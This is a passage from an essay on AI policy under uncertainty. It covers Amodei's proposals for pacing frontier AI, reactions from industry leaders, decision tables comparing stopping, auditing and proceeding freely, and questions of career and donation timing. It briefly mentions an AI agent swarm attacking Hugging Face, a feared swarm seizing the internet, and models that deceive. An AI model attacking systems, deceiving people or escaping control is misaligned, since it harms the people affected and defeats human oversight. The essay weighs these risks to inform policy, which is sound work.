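The letter came out on 28 July and had 1,324 signatures a few days later, according to Willison (2026). The signers included Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, and Boaz Barak, who takes the engineering view of alignment. Some signers added their reasons. Leo Gao of OpenAI thought humanity had to slow down "a deadly race towards an intelligence explosion" to survive. Laura Weidinger of Google wrote that if AI will change as much as electricity did, people should be deliberate about how they introduce it. Narayanan and Kapoor also compare AI to electricity, but they do so to argue that AI is a normal technology.

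Gao and Weidinger could sign the same letter because its request is conditional. Someone who thinks companies will never need to slow down expects to pay only for developing tools for slowing down, while someone who thinks they will need to within two years wants the tools ready by then. *Coordinated pausing*, an earlier proposal by Alaga and Schuett, has a similar structure. A model that fails a test for dangerous abilities triggers a joint pause, so a sceptic who expects every model to pass gives up very little by agreeing.

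The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that this groundwork has to come early, because companies and governments that leave it until an emergency will either fail to coordinate or have to use much worse methods. But someone who expects officials to slow AI down needlessly has a reason to oppose giving them the means to do so, and Yudkowsky, who wants to shut the field down, would probably find the letter far too weak.

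### Amodei's essay and its opponents

In September, Amodei (2026) dropped the condition and argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies should already be improving their models more slowly. AI had begun to speed up its own development that summer, and the attack on Hugging Face had shown him what a group of agents might attempt. He feared that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm could take over the whole internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

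He thought calls for a pause in 2023 made little sense because researchers couldn't have used the time to learn much about deceptive AI from models too weak to deceive anyone. Today's models misbehave in ways researchers can learn from, so he thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

Amodei proposed that outside evaluators work inside each AI company with the same access as employees, that companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the speed of development, and that their governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic immediately committed to the first proposal. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said he agreed that frontier AI development needs to be paced, according to Republic World's *'I Love Technology but I Love People More'*. Elon Musk also backed Amodei.

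*AI Slowdown Debate Splits Tech CEOs* (Asianet Newsable, 2026) reports that President Trump called fears of AI destroying the world a "hoax". On 14 September he phoned Jensen Huang, who was on stage at a conference and put him on loudspeaker. Trump told the audience that slowing down could give China the advantage (Tiền Phong, *CEO Nvidia bật loa ngoài cho hàng trăm người nghe cuộc gọi*). Huang replied that they wouldn't let that happen.

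In ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026), Huang argues that safety is a matter for engineers rather than lawmakers, because people build AI and so can control it, and because the market will punish companies that sell unsafe products. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, agreed. He said every AI company already has the responsibility and incentive to train its models safely, and that Meta had held back its Muse model for several months to test it further.

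Neither man objects to every slowdown. Huang told CBS News that the US should move "as fast as we can" but shouldn't release unsafe products (Free Press Journal, *Nvidia's Jensen Huang Rejects AI Slowdown*). A few weeks earlier, he had said that companies should pace themselves if they felt out of control (Dina, 2026, *Huang said pace yourselves in August. Now he says 0%*). So their dispute with Amodei is largely about whether anyone outside a company should decide if it slows down.

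Market pressure works well on faults that annoy customers, but less well when the harm falls on somebody else or is larger than the company could pay for. The July attack happened during OpenAI's test, before customers had a product to reject, and it hit a company that had no part in the test.

Other critics doubted that the companies would slow down much, or that they had the right motives. Gene Munster, an investor, compared the plan to slowing from 200 miles an hour to 195. He thought the companies were in a *prisoner's dilemma*, in which each does better by carrying on, whatever the others do, though all might be better off if they stopped together. Jack Dorsey, the head of the payments company Block, supported independent evaluation but opposed limits negotiated by the leading AI companies. "Preserving a company's commercial advantage is not a safety objective," he wrote. His objection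 is a good reason to have someone other than those companies set the limits, rather than to have no limits.

### What had changed by December

Trump could accept one of Amodei's precautions without sharing his fears. Amodei (2026) notes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, that the White House Accord on Super Intelligence had recommended steps similar to embedded evaluators.

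In this second essay Amodei still called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", but proposed five principles for legislation. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) sets them out. Companies would have to assess a new frontier model's risks before training it, using it internally or selling it. Government agencies or approved outsiders would test and audit models, and regulators could block a dangerous one. Embedded evaluators would become compulsory. Companies would have to meet stricter safety standards as their models became more capable. They would also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve the next one.

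Anthropic is trying a 14-day version of that wait. Suppose a company would otherwise produce a much better model every six months, and all other work stopped during each wait. Waiting 14 days would slow its progress by about 7%, or from Munster's 200 miles an hour to 186. Waiting 90 days would slow it by a third. The real effects would be smaller, because people and older models could keep working. Still, the wait would give researchers time to examine each model before the company used it to help build another.

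Anthropic also delayed the start of its next model's pretraining from November to January. La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo* quotes Amodei as saying that no security incident had prompted the delay. On the same day, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published *People must remain in control of the future*, which proposes limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. OpenAI would raise the limits as safety methods improved. The piece suggests measuring capability partly by *perplexity*, roughly how poorly a model predicts text.

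Neither company has stopped. Anthropic released two frontier models in November and sold shares to the public for the first time, according to the Bulgarian article *Страх от загуба на контрол*. The article also says that Democrats will take control of Congress in January 2027, which may give Amodei's principles a better chance of becoming law.

### Three options and two ways to choose

Marta's minister could support stopping now, proceeding freely, or proceeding with outside audits and the means to slow down. The table lists an illustrative loss for each option, in arbitrary units, if alignment turns out to be hard and if it turns out to be easy. *Regret* is how much worse an option does than the best option in the same case.

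| Option | Loss if hard | Loss if easy | Regret if hard | Regret if easy | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop now | 10 | 6 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Proceed with audits and the means to slow down | 14 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| Proceed freely | 40 | 0 | 30 | 0 | 30 |

The *expected loss* of an option is the average of its two losses, weighted by their probabilities. If p is the probability that alignment is hard, the expected losses are:

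stop now: 10p + 6(1 − p) = 6 + 4p

proceed with audits: 14p + 2(1 − p) = 2 + 12p

proceed freely: 40p

Auditing has a lower expected loss than proceeding freely when 2 + 12p is less than 40p, so when p is above 2/28, or about 7%. It has a lower expected loss than stopping when 2 + 12p is less than 6 + 4p, so when p is below 50%. Auditing therefore has the lowest expected loss of the three for anyone whose p is between about 7% and 50%.

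Marta gave a 40% chance that nobody would solve alignment in time, which is close enough to her probability that alignment is hard to use here. Her expected losses are 7.6 for stopping, 6.8 for audits and 16 for proceeding freely. For a colleague who puts the probability at 10%, the losses are 6.4, 3.2 and 4, in the same order. Their estimates differ by a factor of four, but both should choose audits. Arguing about whether alignment is like evolution or like aviation would change that only if it moved one of their estimates below 7% or above 50%.

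Someone who rejects all such probabilities can instead use the *minimax regret* rule, which picks the option whose largest regret is smallest. Here that is auditing, with a largest regret of 4. Oddly, the rule would give the same advice even if the chance that alignment is hard were one in a billion, because it ignores probabilities. It also still requires estimates of the losses.

### When people dispute the losses

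Each loss in the table is the sum of a fixed loss and the expected loss from a catastrophe. The fixed loss, from delayed cures for example, is 6 for stopping, 2 for audits and 0 for proceeding freely, whether alignment is hard or easy. A catastrophe adds a loss of 40. If alignment is hard, the chance of a catastrophe is 10% after stopping (since someone may carry on in secret), 30% with audits, and 100% when companies proceed freely. The loss for audits in that case is therefore 2 + 0.3 × 40 = 14. People can dispute any of these numbers, and the table below changes some of them.

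| What someone might believe instead | Changed numbers | Audits have the lowest expected loss when p is |
|---|---|---|
| No change | – | 7% to 50% |
| A catastrophe is ten times as bad | 40 becomes 400 | 0.7% to 5% |
| Audits miss most dangers | Audits' 30% becomes 70% | Never |
| If careful companies stop, reckless ones build AI first | Stopping's 10% becomes 60% | Above 7% |
| Slowing down loses a race with China | Audits cost 10, stopping costs 30 | Above 36% |

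Someone who cares a lot about future generations might hold the first of these beliefs. Under that belief, Marta and her colleague should both want to stop, and only people who put p at 5% or less should disagree. If audits miss most dangers, Marta should want to stop and her colleague should want to proceed freely, so in that case their disagreement about alignment matters. They would also disagree on the last line, where Marta would only slightly prefer audits.

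Marta should therefore find out which line of the table is closest to the truth. Mowshowitz's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* gives some reason to fear the third. He says companies could satisfy a requirement to publish risk reports without revealing much, and that evaluators haven't received the full access Anthropic and OpenAI promised, partly because the companies have trade secrets to protect. An audit that can't block a model may also change nothing. Marta may know more about this than an AI researcher, since governments have long audited banks and factories.

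The losses on the last line look too high for at least some policies. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese companies are six or seven months behind American ones, and would be 13 or 14 months behind if they couldn't learn from the American companies. If American companies held finished models back for another six months, Chinese companies would have fewer new models to copy, so the gap might hardly change. Limits on computing power would reduce the lead, but probably not eliminate it. These are one analyst's estimates, and they don't cover a slowdown that lasts ten years. China's cooperation is also uncertain, since it has called pacing a "Cold War tactic", according to TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’*.

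### Should governments use these probabilities at all?

Narayanan and Kapoor think governments shouldn't base policy on anyone's estimate of the probability of an AI existential catastrophe. Like Shendruk, they argue that neither past cases nor a tested theory can supply this probability, so the estimates are only guesses made to look precise (*AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, 2024).

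They doubt that good forecasting records help, because scoring rules barely penalize people who exaggerate tiny risks. The Brier score, a common measure of forecasting error, squares the gap between the forecast and what happened. Someone who gives a 1% chance to an event that never happens gets a penalty of 0.01², or 0.0001. A forecaster could repeatedly give 1% to events whose true chance is one in a million and still have an excellent score.

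Their other argument is about legitimacy. A government that restricts what people may do owes them a justification they can examine, and a forecaster's subjective estimate doesn't provide one. They recommend policies that fit a wide range of risk estimates and would be useful even if the risk were negligible. In *AI as Normal Technology* they call their broader preference *resilience*, meaning preparing society to notice, limit and recover from harms that nobody has predicted exactly. Examples include transparency requirements and whistleblower protection, which *AI 2027* also supports.

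Scott Alexander defended subjective probabilities in his 2024 essay *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities*. People who refuse to give a number still have to say that something is "unlikely", which is the same judgement in a vaguer form. Giving a number also doesn't imply having much evidence for it. Someone can say 50% about a coin they have tested a thousand times or about a question they have never studied.

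A policy decision implies a range for p even when the people making it refuse to use p. A government that accepts the losses in the first table and lets companies proceed freely is acting as if p were below 7%. Resilience depends on somebody being able to recover, so it is a good answer to a flood of AI cyberattacks but not to a permanent loss of control.

Narayanan and Kapoor are right about exact figures. A law that applied when p was 6% but not when it was 5% would be absurd, since nobody can tell the two apart. But to use the table, a minister only has to judge whether p is between 7% and 50%, and then defend the losses in public, where others can examine them. A minister who thinks even that is impossible can still adopt the policies Narayanan and Kapoor recommend, and many sceptics who find a 1% risk too high would support those policies.

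### Waiting for evidence

Governments could also wait until researchers know more. But AI changes quickly and evidence about its risks arrives slowly, which creates what the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 experts led by Yoshua Bengio, calls an "evidence dilemma". Acting early may entrench measures that don't work, but waiting for proof may leave people exposed to serious harm. The report describes ways to make the dilemma less severe, such as using several layers of safeguards so that one failure isn't disastrous and strengthening society's ability to absorb shocks, but it doesn't recommend particular policies.

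Suppose a government lets companies proceed freely for a year, then learns for certain whether alignment is hard. If it is, the government brings in audits late, for a loss of 20 instead of the earlier 14 for starting them now. Waiting has an expected loss of 20p, compared with 2 + 12p for starting audits now, so waiting is better if p is below 25%. Marta's colleague, who puts p at 10%, should wait.

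But suppose there is only an even chance that the evidence arrives in time. If it doesn't and alignment is hard, the loss is the full 40. The average loss from waiting when alignment is hard is then 30, so waiting is better only if 30p is less than 2 + 12p, or p is below about 11%. The colleague is now almost indifferent between waiting and acting. The case for waiting therefore depends on whether the evidence will come soon enough and whether a late response will still work, and people who call for more evidence rarely ask about either. The government can cheaply improve the chances of both by requiring companies to report incidents and by drafting the emergency law now.

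### Spreading effort across several views

An organization that can't tell which view is right may be able to prepare for more than one. Anthropic's *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023) described three scenarios. In the optimistic one, existing training methods are largely enough to make advanced AI safe, and Anthropic should focus on preventing misuse and spreading the benefits. In the intermediate one, catastrophe is a real possibility, but enough scientific work can prevent it. In the pessimistic one, nobody can make AI safe once it is much more capable than people, and Anthropic should gather the evidence and raise the alarm so that others could stop the technology.

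Anthropic planned a range of research that would be useful in more than one of these scenarios and help show which was true. It wrote that signs of the pessimistic scenario might be sudden and hard to spot, so the company should assume that scenario was possible until it had good evidence otherwise.

This works for research, because a company can give one team to each scenario. It works much less well for the decision to train a more capable model, because the company must either train it or not. According to Amodei's essays, Anthropic is still building frontier models, but more slowly. It has moved dozens of technical staff from other work to safety and security, and is moving more than a hundred others. Amodei writes that if the company ever came to believe that AI couldn't be built safely, "we would stop". But Mowshowitz sees no explanation of how Anthropic would find this out. The promise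 would be much more useful if Anthropic listed the results that would make it stop.

The grant-maker Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, takes a similar approach to much larger disagreements. Its co-founder Holden Karnofsky described it in *Worldview Diversification* (2016). A *worldview* here is a set of debatable beliefs that favours one kind of giving, for example that preventing global catastrophes matters most, or that the suffering of farm animals matters a great deal. The organization puts substantial sums behind each worldview it finds plausible, rather than giving everything to the most convincing one.

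Karnofsky's main reason is diminishing returns. The first million dollars in a neglected field pays for its best projects, while the hundredth pays for weaker ones. Suppose a donor gives one worldview a 60% chance of being right and another 40%, and the good that money does rises with its square root, so four times the money does twice the good. The best split is in proportion to the squares of the probabilities:

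0.6² : 0.4² = 0.36 : 0.16, or 69% and 31%

That split does 20% more expected good than giving everything to the favourite. If returns didn't diminish, the favourite should get everything. Karnofsky also valued keeping staff who understood several fields, so that the organization could change its mind without starting again.

Splitting money can also be wasteful. If a donor pays one group to campaign for open release of AI models and another to campaign against it, the two campaigns might cancel each other out. It makes more sense to divide a budget between projects that each help if one view is right and do little harm if the other is.

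### One person's work, study and money

An individual has less room to diversify because she can usually do only one job at a time, so timing matters more. In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), the philosopher Toby Ord argued that work done shortly before a danger arrives can draw on better knowledge of its form. Earlier work can set a field's direction, build the worker's skills and bring in more people.

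Ines, a hypothetical physics graduate, can take a junior job in AI safety now or first spend three years on a doctorate that will make her twice as productive. If the important decisions about AI are T years away, she would do T units of useful work by taking the job now and 2 × (T − 3) by doing the doctorate first. These are equal when T is six, so she should take the job if T is less than six and do the doctorate if it is more.

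Suppose she thinks there is a 40% chance that T is 4 years and a 60% chance that it is 12. The job then gives 0.4 × 4 + 0.6 × 12 = 8.8 units on average, and the doctorate gives 0.4 × 2 + 0.6 × 18 = 11.6. She should do the doctorate, even though she would get only half as much done as in the job if T is 4 years.

That assumes a unit of work is worth the same in both cases. It might be worth more if time is short, because there are still few people in the field and others won't have time to join. The job becomes the better choice once a unit in the short case is worth more than 4.5 times a unit in the long one. But a beginner may have little influence in four years, when the people already in senior positions will make most of the decisions. If so, she should give the short case less weight, however likely it is. She should also ask whether AI will soon do whatever the doctorate would teach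 her, since the calculation assumes her new skills keep their value for nine years.

The two choices differ less if Ines can reverse them. A doctoral student can often take a year's leave when an urgent job appears, but someone who turns down a funded place may not get another. Marta can ask for a two-year transfer to an AI policy unit with a right to return, and would also find out whether she is good at the work. She could learn the same thing by resigning, but she would have no right to return.

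Donating, by contrast, is harder to reverse than waiting, because money saved can still be given later. Suppose Marta's savings grow by 5% a year, and she thinks there is a 10% chance each year that it will become too late to influence AI. Waiting a year turns £100 into an expected 0.9 × £105 = £94.50 of useful giving. She should wait only if another year of reading would help her choose a charity that does at least 6% more good per pound. A beginner may well learn that much in a year, but someone who has followed the field for ten years probably won't. Anthropic's share sale might also have made some people who worry about AI rich. If they give much of the money away, the best projects may soon need Marta's £100 less than they do today.

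Someone who expects the world to be unrecognizable by 2035 should be more careful about spending her pension. The pension won't matter much if AI makes everybody rich or kills everybody, but if neither happens, she will need the money when she is a few decades older.
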